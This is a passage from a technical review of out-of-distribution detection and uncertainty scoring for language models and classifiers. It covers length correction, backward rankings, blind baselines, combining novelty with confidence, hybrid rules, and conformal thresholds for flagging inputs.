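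*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found length more useful, even with a language model as the judge. On Mistral 7B, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.694 for Eigenscore, which uses the model's hidden states to measure how consistent several answers are. But on Llama 3.1 8B, length scored 0.671, lower than every published method in the comparison. A builder therefore has to run the length-only baseline on each system.

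Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that uncertainty measured by total probability rose with the length of the output, while perplexity, which averages over tokens, fell. They fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Suppose the line for familiar inputs is 3 + 0.02 × length. A 200-token input that scores 8 has a predicted score of 7, leaving 1. A 20-token input that scores 5 has a predicted score of 3.4, leaving 1.6, so after the correction it ranks as less familiar than the longer input.

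The line has to be fitted to the system's own data because the trend with length can differ between models and tasks. Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity fell with length on translation, summarisation and maths with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation of +0.841 on trivia-style questions with the chat version. The correction can also remove useful information if longer outputs really are worse, so for summaries and maths problems Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to graded outputs and add that trend back.

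### A tight group with a farther centre

Controlling for length did not help the distance score on hate speech. Its AUROC was 0.444 on held-out tweets matched for length. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 from the same nine features, so the features did contain information about the difference. Results were similar for toxic messages, with 0.457 for the distance score and 0.656 for the classifier.

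One would expect the hateful tweets to lie closer to the reference mean than the harmless ones, but on average their centre was farther away. To see how both can be true, take a group of inputs with feature vectors z, centre ν and covariance C. Let μ be the reference mean and P the inverse of the reference covariance. Write each deviation from the reference as

z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ).

Squaring this gives three terms. The term in (ν − μ) is the same for every input. The cross term averages to zero, because a group's deviations from its own centre cancel out. The term in (z − ν) averages to tr(PC), the group's spread on the detector's scale. So

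average of (z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ) = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC).

The average squared distance is the squared displacement of the centre plus the spread. For a similar reason, likelihood models of images can assign higher likelihood to novel inputs than to familiar ones, as Nalisnick and colleagues showed with their variance formula.

Suppose there is one feature, the reference mean is 0 and P is 1. Five familiar inputs lie at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and three novel ones at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The familiar inputs are centred at 0 with a spread of 8, so their average squared distance from the reference mean is 8. The novel inputs are centred farther away, at 1, but their spread is only 0.17, so their average is 1.17. Each novel input is farther from 0 than only one of the five familiar inputs, so scoring by distance gives an AUROC of 0.2. Ranking the inputs by value instead gives 0.6, since each novel input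 is higher than three of the five familiar ones.

On the held-out tweets, the position of the hateful group's centre raised its average squared distance by 0.38 relative to the harmless group, but its smaller spread lowered it by 2.08. For spam, both the displacement and the spread were larger, and the distance score worked, with an AUROC of 0.742.

Saghir tested how spread affects detection by moving each novel point towards or away from its group's centre until the two groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic messages. On spam it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's wide scatter had made it easier to detect. The adjustment needs labels and changes feature values instead of texts, so it can be used to diagnose a detector but not to repair it.

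The identity is about averages, while AUROC compares individual inputs. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, equalising the spread gave toxic comments the larger average squared distance, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488.

Backward rankings appeared on some tasks and not others. Besides Civil Comments, ironic tweets had an AUROC of 0.435 with ordinary tweets as the reference. But in ten earlier evaluations, on topics, reviews and unsafe prompts, the score was clearly above chance in five and inconclusive in the other five. The problem also occurs with more ordinary features than Saghir's. Measuring the distance to the nearest reference texts in averaged hidden states gave an AUROC of only 0.302 on toxic messages. A builder can catch such a failure by checking the score's AUROC on each kind of novel input, even when a trained classifier does well on the same features.

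### Fixing the direction before the test

The obvious repair for a backward score is to reverse it. If A(s) is the AUROC of a score s, reversing its sign gives

A(−s) = 1 − A(s),

so 0.444 on hate speech becomes 0.556. But a builder who looks at the test labels and reports the better direction is reporting

max(A, 1 − A) = 0.5 + |A − 0.5|,

which can never fall below 0.5. This measures separability, meaning how different the two groups' scores are. A deployed detector has to rank an input without knowing its label, so its direction must be part of the design. The choice also flatters useless scores. With 50 familiar and 50 novel inputs, a score that carries no information has an average AUROC of 0.5, but always picking the better direction raises the average to about 0.55.

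Choosing the score's direction on separate labelled data is legitimate, and Saghir's choices also worked on new examples from the same four sources, raising the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. But the detector is then no longer built from familiar data alone, and its direction suits only the kind of novelty in the labelled data. For example, reversing the score to suit hate speech would lower its AUROC on spam from 0.742 to 0.258.

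### Language, format and wording

A change of language can dominate a distance score. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to detect misbehaviour by language models. The method wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili texts. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data cut this to 7.6%, with little effect on the share of misbehaviour caught. A test set therefore needs harmless texts in every language that users write in.

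The direction of a score could also change with the language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained on English hidden states did worse in other languages. It illustrates a possible cause with an invented example, in which wrong answers cluster around −5 on some feature and right ones around 5 in English, but wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10 in Urdu. A detector that learned the English rule would misclassify almost every Urdu answer. Training on all the languages together restored most of the performance.

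Format is harder to separate from novelty, because novel inputs often come from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with perfect accuracy. When they removed whatever the source dataset, number of answer options and response length could predict, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. However, each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the source also removed the label. The experiment can't show whether the classifier detected format or kind of reasoning, so the result is weaker than the title suggests.

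The same doubt applies to *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), which detects harmful text by its distance from safe text. When the detector caught 95% of offensive posts from the OffensEval collection, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system. But the safe texts came from collections of instructions for chat assistants, so a detector that only recognised social-media posts would have done well too. The paper also reports success in more than 14 languages after fitting the detector to English alone, but a detector that only recognised foreign text would have an advantage in that test. Testing on harmless posts from the same collections as the offensive ones, and on harmless texts in the same languages, would settle both questions. Saghir's jailbreak test also drew its harmless and harmful prompts from different collections, so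 part of the 0.850 remains in doubt even after matching for length.

A builder can check whether wording alone distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs by training a simple classifier that sees only the text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) did this for scores used to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. One test set, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 with pages on events from 2023 onwards. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published score identified 43.2% of the training texts, while a word-counting classifier that did not use the model identified 94.7%. Simple text-only methods beat the best published results on all eight datasets in the paper. Wording can differ even between texts written a month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those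 from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a conference template.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a milder case. A classifier using the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B was 98.2% accurate at recognising questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Classifiers using only features of the question's text reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because nearly all such questions name a year. The hidden states had a larger advantage in predicting whether the model would decline a question or answer it wrongly, where they beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points.

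Whether a text-only classifier's success discredits the detector depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to tell whether the model saw a text in training, a date in the text can reveal the answer, and the test is worthless. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) therefore requires test sets that nobody could tell apart from the text alone. If the detector is meant to catch requests outside what a bank assistant should handle, the wording is supposed to differ, and the classifier's most useful words show what the detector may be responding to. Words like "garlic" are fine because they reflect a topic outside banking, but if a greeting appears only in the novel set, the builder should rewrite the set.

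Subtracting the text-only result from the detector's doesn't remove the need for comparable sets, because the correction is itself an estimate. In Braun's work on whether models had seen test questions in training, one result looked significant at p = 0.0075. When he included the uncertainty in the correction, p rose to 0.0745.

Another useful check is how much a score adds to information already available. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from a model's output, then added the model's hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

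### Features chosen on the test data

Saghir chose nine features from a list of 21 by dropping one at a time and keeping the set that best separated familiar from novel texts on the four tasks. For each task, the search treated either high or low scores as the sign of novelty, whichever worked better, and the average AUROC was 0.721. With the direction fixed in advance, the same features scored 0.628 on the same data and 0.575 on held-out examples. Reporting only the search result would have made a weak detector look useful. The drop from 0.628 to 0.575 may be partly chance, since the held-out jailbreak test had only 18 matched prompts of each kind.

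To check whether the search had caused the backward rankings, Saghir repeated it four times, each time leaving out the task used for evaluation. Toxic messages and hate speech still scored below chance, at 0.430 and 0.431, while jailbreak prompts and spam scored 0.777 and 0.818. This doesn't fully rule out selection, because the original list of 21 was designed with the same tasks in mind.

Choosing a layer creates the same bias. Kazei reports his classifier's best result across 29 layers and compares it with the best of four text-only classifiers. He warns that this slightly favours the hidden states even when they contain no extra information, so an advantage of a point or two means little. A builder should choose the layer, the number of neighbours and any other settings using one group of novel inputs, then report results on another.

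### More than one model

Saghir repeated the distance test on five models from four families, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 as with Qwen3-0.6B. The exception was toxic messages on SmolLM2, where it was exactly 0.500. This is good evidence that the backward rankings aren't specific to one model. All five models received the same texts, though, so the results don't show that backward rankings would occur on other tasks.

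Other findings vary much more between models. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity rose steeply with answer length on Llama but fell with it on Mistral, where the correlation was −0.423. Kazei measured how much better hidden states are than text-only features at predicting whether a model will answer obscure factual questions correctly. The gain was 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. A builder with time to test only one more model would probably learn more from a different family than from a larger version of the same model.

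## Combining unfamiliarity with confidence

An unfamiliarity score that passes these checks is worth adding to confidence only if it catches errors that confidence misses. It can, mainly when a model answers an unfamiliar input confidently but wrongly.

### Four kinds of input

| Input | Model | Example | Score that gives a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Confident | A routine billing question, or a common misconception | Neither |
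| Familiar | Unsure | A comment that some people find offensive and others don't | Confidence |
| Unfamiliar | Confident | A CNN article that a BBC summariser reduces to "All images are copyrighted" | Unfamiliarity |
| Unfamiliar | Unsure | A chat dialogue given to the same summariser | Both |

Most confident answers to familiar inputs are right, but some are wrong, and neither score can reveal these errors. Suppose someone asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the model says yes with 95% confidence because the belief is common in its training text. The distance is small because the question is ordinary, and the confidence is high, so only a check against an outside source would find the mistake.

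Distance also misses errors on familiar inputs with no clear answer. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested hate-speech classifiers on tweets that human annotators had disagreed about. On these tweets, which can look just like the training tweets, the maximum softmax probability predicted the classifiers' errors slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance and much better than robust density estimation.

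Unfamiliar inputs that a model answers confidently are the ones where distance can add information. Many of these answers are right, as when the film-review classifier handled Yelp reviews well. But under a severe shift, so many can be wrong that confidence stops being useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly degraded pictures. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the degradation got worse, and for the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning the withheld answers were more accurate than average.

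### Predicting the quality of a summary

Ren and colleagues measured how well each score predicts the quality of generated text. Their summariser dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, but few studies since have tested this so directly. They took 100 articles or dialogues from each of four collections, and three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness and fluency. They used the median rating, divided by 5, as the measure of quality.

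They compared scores with ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the score and the raters order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Ties aside, a correlation of 0.256 means that the two agree on about 63 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the table, a positive correlation always means that the score tends to rank better summaries as better.

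| Score | BBC news (familiar) | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average human rating* | 0.698 | 0.624 | 0.450 | 0.376 | 0.537 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Binary classifier, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
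| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity predicted summary quality on BBC news but was almost useless on dialogues, where its correlation with quality was 0.068. The output distance showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.053 on BBC news and 0.314 on dialogues. With 100 summaries per collection, an uninformative score would typically have a correlation within about 0.07 of zero, so 0.053 and 0.068 could both be due to chance.

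The input distance has a correlation of 0.336 with quality when the four collections are pooled (last column), but almost none within three of them. It separates the collections, whose average quality differs, so it predicts quality mostly by indicating which collection an article came from. That is useful if the operator's traffic is similarly mixed.

The binary classifier was the best detector of CNN and Daily Mail articles but the worst predictor of quality on the pooled data, because its scores barely distinguish those articles from dialogues. An operator who wants to predict quality therefore shouldn't choose a detector by its AUROC for novelty.

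Ren and colleagues also tried a separate model that judges whether a summary follows from its article. It reached 0.381 on the pooled data, about the same as the output distance, and 0.337 on BBC news, which was better than either combination in the table. It needs much more computation, because every summary has to pass through another network.

### Adding the two scores

Perplexity and distance have different scales, so adding the raw numbers would let one of them dominate. Ren and colleagues replace each score with its percentile rank,

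PR(x) = 100 × R(x)/N,

where R(x) is the position of x in a list of N inputs sorted from the lowest score to the highest. They then add the two ranks. Here are three summaries from a list of 100, where a higher rank is a worse sign.

| Summary | Perplexity rank | Unfamiliarity rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 85 | 10 | 95 |

A ranks as the most reliable of the three on perplexity alone, but the sum ranks A last and B first. The article about the man who jumped into a Kansas City creek is a real case like A. Its summary was useless and had one of the three worst sums among the CNN and Daily Mail articles the researchers scored.

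The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and the two distances. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random tenth of the data, using word overlap with a reference summary as the measure of quality, and tested it against the human ratings. It did only slightly better than adding ranks, which needs no reference summaries.

Adding ranks has a drawback in daily use, because an input's rank depends on the other inputs in the list. In a batch of ordinary requests, some request still ranks 95th for unfamiliarity. An operator can avoid this by ranking each new input against a fixed sample of past traffic that contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With equal weights, a useless score can also make the combined score worse. On BBC news, adding the input distance to perplexity lowered the correlation from 0.256 to 0.186.

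Translation gave a similar but weaker result. Perplexity correlated with quality nearly as well on the pooled collections (0.286) as on familiar sentences (0.309), so it left less room for improvement. Adding the rank of the input distance raised the pooled correlation to 0.361, but lowered it from 0.225 to 0.154 on text about computing and from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran.

### Withholding the worst answers

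Ren and colleagues plot quality against abstention to show an operator how much better the displayed answers will be, which a correlation doesn't directly measure. They sort all the outputs by a score, remove the worst-scoring share α, and compute the average quality of the rest. Repeating this for every α gives a curve, which rises early if the score is good.

Suppose five summaries have ratings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.56. If a score ranks the 0.2 summary first for removal, removing it raises the average to 0.65, and removing the 0.4 next raises it to 0.73. If the score ranks one of the 0.8s first, removing it lowers the average to 0.50.

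On the summaries, the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. The area under the curve was 0.481 for the regression, 0.478 for the added ranks, 0.474 for the output distance alone and 0.458 for perplexity. Averaged over the curve, summaries kept using the regression were rated about 5% higher than those kept using perplexity. This gain is modest, and the output distance alone provided most of it.

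When the operator withheld outputs by their summed ranks, the order was sensible: the Reddit stories and dialogues went first, and the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles stayed almost complete until more than 30% of the outputs were withheld. For translations, perplexity was a better single score than distance unless the operator withheld more than 65% of the outputs, which few services could accept.

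### When a second score can help

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, explain why some systems benefit from a second score and others don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer to input x is right are

Pr(right | x) / Pr(wrong | x) = [p(x | right) / p(x | wrong)] × [Pr(right) / Pr(wrong)].

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking answers by their chance of being right is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio in the middle. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, withholding answers by any other ranking leaves at least as many wrong answers for the same number of right answers withheld. If a classifier's confidence equals the chance of being right on each input, it already gives this best ranking, so a second score can't improve it.

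Calibration on average does not ensure a good ranking. The support assistant that gave 80% confidence to both billing and tax questions was calibrated overall, but it did much better on billing, so a score that separates the two would improve the ranking.

The likelihood ratio can also be used to combine scores. If two scores are independent given whether the answer is right, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If a certain level of confidence is nine times as common among its right answers as among its wrong ones, observing it raises the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. If the input's distance is six times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, the odds then fall to 6 to 1, or 86%. In practice the scores are rarely independent, so developers have to learn each score's weight from graded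 answers.

Heng and Soh apply the same idea to distance. They compute one Mahalanobis distance to training examples the classifier got right and another to those it got wrong, then use the difference. This is the relative distance with wrong answers as the background. It measures how much an input resembles past mistakes, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than whether the input is new. However, the method needs labelled mistakes.

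Labelled mistakes can help even if they come from a different source than the new inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages and tested it on an even mix of Wikipedia questions and questions from another dataset, such as news or trivia. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether BERT's answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The classifier's training data included 1,600 questions from a third dataset that was not used in the test.

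| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on familiar and other unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the improvement came from combining several easily computed numbers, and the unfamiliar questions added a little more. None of the seven numbers measures distance from the training data, although passage length may partly indicate where a question came from. Even the best classifier was far from perfect, especially for an operator who needs 90% accuracy.

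### Switching between scores

Adding ranks treats all inputs alike, but the hybrid method of Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues uses a different rule for each kind of input. It ranks a new input's scores against those of stored examples.

1. If the input's distance is very small and the classifier is fairly confident, the final score is the rank of its softmax uncertainty among the clearly familiar examples only. This group is small, so the rank is low.
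2. If the distance is very small but the classifier is unsure, the final score is the rank of its uncertainty among all the examples, which is high.
3. Otherwise, the final score is (1 − α) times the rank of the distance plus α times the rank of the uncertainty, both among all the examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 stored examples, 100 of them clearly familiar. A familiar input with a confident prediction might rank 40th among the 100 and score 40. A familiar input with an uncertain prediction might rank 950th among all 1,000 and score 950. With α = 0.5, an unfamiliar input that ranks 900th for distance and 300th for uncertainty scores 600. The score for unfamiliar inputs still uses the softmax probability because a classifier can generalise beyond its training data. The researchers choose α and the two thresholds on labelled examples held back from the training set.

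They tested the method on eight classification tasks with BERT and ELECTRA, a model of similar size. The table gives ELECTRA's area under the risk–coverage curve, which adds up the errors that remain as an operator accepts more answers. Lower values are better, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ParaDetox) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
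| Subtle hate speech (ToxiGen) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Implicit hate speech | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

With each model, the hybrid beat both distance alone and softmax probability alone on six of the eight tasks, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Distance alone worked very badly on Amazon reviews, and the hybrid avoided this by relying mostly on softmax probability. The hybrid added less than 5% to the running time, whereas an ensemble of several trained models added 400%.

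The hybrid helped least when the test data differed most from the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it did this best on Amazon reviews, the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments, and implicit hate speech. The researchers suggest that most errors on such tasks come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance alone handles well. Their own results don't support this, because the density score used in that analysis did worse with ELECTRA than the softmax probability did on all three tasks.

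The ParaDetox result also shows that distance can be useful even when the source of the data doesn't change. As a group, the test comments were nearly indistinguishable from the training comments, yet using the distance reduced the area by more than half. Familiar data also contains unusual examples, and a classifier may be confidently wrong about them.

### Generated answers from larger models

Ren and colleagues averaged a text's token vectors and measured one distance, but this method predicts errors much less well in newer models. In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that on most tasks such a distance ranked the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B no better than chance. Their token-level distances, fitted to good answers and combined across layers by a regression, did better. They then tried adding the probability of the whole answer, either as another input to the regression or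 through the hybrid rule.

The table gives the quality gained by withholding Llama 3.1 8B's answers in order of the score, on six sets of questions. A value of 0 means the score does no better than withholding at random, and 1 means the order is perfect.

| Questions | Probability alone | Token distances alone | Both, by regression | Both, by hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
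| CoQA (reading, in conversation) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

The distances help a lot on maths and multiple choice, but little or not at all on short factual answers, where probability alone already works well. The large gain on MMLU depends on the model. With Gemma 2 9B, the regression scored 0.769, lower than the 0.784 for probability alone.

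These combined scores need graded answers, so they can themselves fail on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained the regression on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, its score fell to 0.122, below the 0.277 of probability alone. The hybrid rule was steadier. In the same kind of test, it scored about the same as probability alone on TruthfulQA (0.283 against 0.277) and medical questions (0.355 against 0.356), and it still helped on SciQ (0.644) and MMLU (0.770). The hybrid rule is therefore the better choice for an operator who has graded answers for only some tasks, but the operator still needs to check that it beats probability on the rest.

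A better confidence score can sometimes be an alternative to adding a distance from reference data. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*, the probability of a model's whole output had an AUROC of 0.626 for detecting errors on tweets. Using only the probabilities of the tokens in the extracted name raised the AUROC to 0.721 and required no reference data.

### Novelty scores adapted to reasoning errors

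*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2026) takes two scores designed to detect novel images and uses them to find wrong answers to reasoning questions. To generate each token, the model multiplies its last hidden state z by a weight vector w for each possible token, adds a bias b if it has one, and gives the highest probability to the token with the highest result.

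One of their scores measures how closely z points in the same direction as the weight vector of the preferred token. The other measures how far z would have to move before the model preferred a different token c,

distance to c = (score of preferred token − score of c) / ‖w_preferred − w_c‖.

The researchers divide this by ‖z − μ‖, where μ is the average hidden state in the training data, then average over the alternative tokens and all the steps of the answer. A small result is a sign of error. Only the developer can compute μ when a model's training data is secret, so for such models the researchers replace μ with the point where all the tokens' scores would be closest to equal. For models without biases, that point is zero.

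Despite their origin, these scores are closer to confidence scores than to measures of unfamiliarity, because they don't compare the input with any reference data. The numerator is the same gap between token scores that softmax turns into probabilities, but it is scaled differently. Doubling the length of z in a model without biases doubles every gap and makes the softmax probability more extreme, but leaves the new score unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

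| Model and questions | Perplexity | Maximum softmax probability | Direction score | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K maths | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, algebra | 0.729 | 0.660 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 0.619 | 0.499 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K maths | 0.715 | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
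| Qwen3 32B, common sense | 0.584 | | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K maths | 0.769 | | 0.758 | 0.806 |

The boundary score beat perplexity in every row, usually by 0.03 to 0.10. The direction score only tied with the maximum softmax probability on Llama's common-sense questions, and it did worse than perplexity on maths with the largest model. The algebra test had 254 questions, so differences of 0.03 there may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Computing the scores adds about 2% to the time per token.

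Their test on TruthfulQA covers errors that both signals seem to miss. With Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.638, the direction score with 0.682 and the boundary score with 0.678. Models are therefore somewhat less sure, on average, when they repeat a misconception. But many of these errors still look like confident, correct answers, since a random wrong answer scores worse than a random right one only about two times in three.

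### What the flags cost

Withholding the output for every unfamiliar input is simple, but Kamath and colleagues call it too conservative because models often answer such inputs correctly. In the summarisation experiment, a perfect novelty detector would have left only the 100 BBC summaries, with an average rating of 0.698. Including the CNN and Daily Mail summaries would have doubled the number shown and lowered the average only to 0.661, a trade-off that a news service would probably accept.

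Such experiments also include a much larger share of unfamiliar inputs than most services receive. Three-quarters of the rated summaries came from unfamiliar collections. On BBC news alone, the regression correlated less with quality (0.235) than perplexity did (0.256), so a service that receives almost only familiar articles might gain nothing from the regression.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 95% are right when the input is familiar and 60% when it is unfamiliar. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones, and the operator withholds every flagged answer.

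| | Half the inputs unfamiliar | 2% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before flagging | 225 | 57 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 181 | 10 |
| Right answers withheld | 294 | 57 |
| Right answers lost per error caught | 1.6 | 5.9 |

When half the inputs are unfamiliar, withholding answers to flagged inputs removes four-fifths of the errors that remain after filtering by confidence. The detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs equally well when they make up only 2% of inputs, but withholding then removes about a sixth of those errors, and most of the withheld answers are correct answers to ordinary questions.

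Before relying on a detector, operators can test whether it adds anything to confidence on their own system. They grade a sample of the model's confident answers, some flagged by the detector and some not, and compare the error rates. If the flagged answers are wrong no more often than the others, the detector adds nothing to confidence on that traffic, however high its AUROC for novelty. In the example, when half the inputs are unfamiliar, 38% of flagged answers and 8% of the others are wrong. When only 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, the error rates are 14% and 5%. With gaps like these, the operator still has to decide how many good answers to give up to catch the errors.

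## Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

After deciding how many good answers to give up, an operator has to set a matching threshold, usually without novel inputs to tune it on. Familiar inputs are enough to limit false alarms. As in the typicality test, the operator scores reference data held back from the fitting and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of the scores exceeds. With 1,000 held-back requests and a limit of 1%, the detector flags any input that scores above the tenth-highest of them.

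The held-back sample should contain only familiar inputs. Suppose an operator uses last month's traffic without checking it, and 2% of those inputs are novel and score above all the rest. A threshold set to flag the top 1% of the sample then falls in the middle of the novel inputs' scores, so the detector will miss about half of the similar inputs that arrive later.

### Conformal p-values

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version of this rule that works with any detector. It converts a new input's score s into a conformal p-value,

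p = (1 + number of held-back inputs that score s or higher) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of held-back inputs. If 4 of 1,000 held-back requests score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. The detector flags the input if p is no higher than a chosen limit α.

If the new input comes from the same source as the held-back ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Therefore

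Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α,

and a familiar input sets off the alarm with a probability of at most α. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds even when the detector models the data badly, for example with a single Gaussian fitted to several clusters.

This guarantee doesn't cover recall. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it, and at α = 0.01 would flag about 1% of novel inputs. A detector that ranks inputs backward, like the likelihood models that rated house numbers as more familiar than photographs, would flag even fewer.

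This guarantee, like those of some calibration methods, no longer holds when the inputs change. A threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary questions to a tax assistant in October could flag far more than 1% in April.

A small sample limits the threshold too. With n held-back inputs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). For 50 inputs that minimum is 0.0196, so a detector with a 1% limit would never flag anything. It would need at least 99 held-back inputs.

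The 1% limit holds on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so even a larger sample can give a false alarm rate above it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the spread around that average. By its formula, an operator who sets a 1% limit with 200 held-back inputs has about a 20% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 1.5%. With 1,600 inputs, the chance is about 3%. The paper also offers corrected p-values that hold for at least 90% of operators. With 1,000 held-back inputs, one of these corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs and misses more novel ones.

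Some systems check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it. Twenty independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so the false-alarm limit has to apply to the whole answer. One way to do this is to set the threshold using the highest score that each held-back answer reaches. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors with a single calibrated threshold on step-by-step maths solutions. The monitors kept false alarms within the chosen limit and caught wrong answers earlier than more complicated methods did.

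### A detector for specialised medical models

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used conformal p-values with two specialised versions of Llama 2. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye disease, and MentaLLaMA looks for signs of mental illness in social-media posts. Both make mistakes outside their fields. MentaLLaMA, for example, tends to connect questions on other subjects to mental health.

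Their score is based on the hypothesis that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly, so switching off a few neurons is less likely to change its answers in that field. The procedure for each question is as follows.

1. The model answers normally.
2. The detector picks a layer and lists the 30 neurons that were most active on the last token of the answer.
3. It switches off five of them, then ten, and so on up to 30, and the model answers again each time.
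4. Another language model compares each new answer with the original, and the process stops when the meaning changes.
5. The unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the share of the layer's neurons that were off at that point. Comparing it with the scores of held-back questions gives a p-value.

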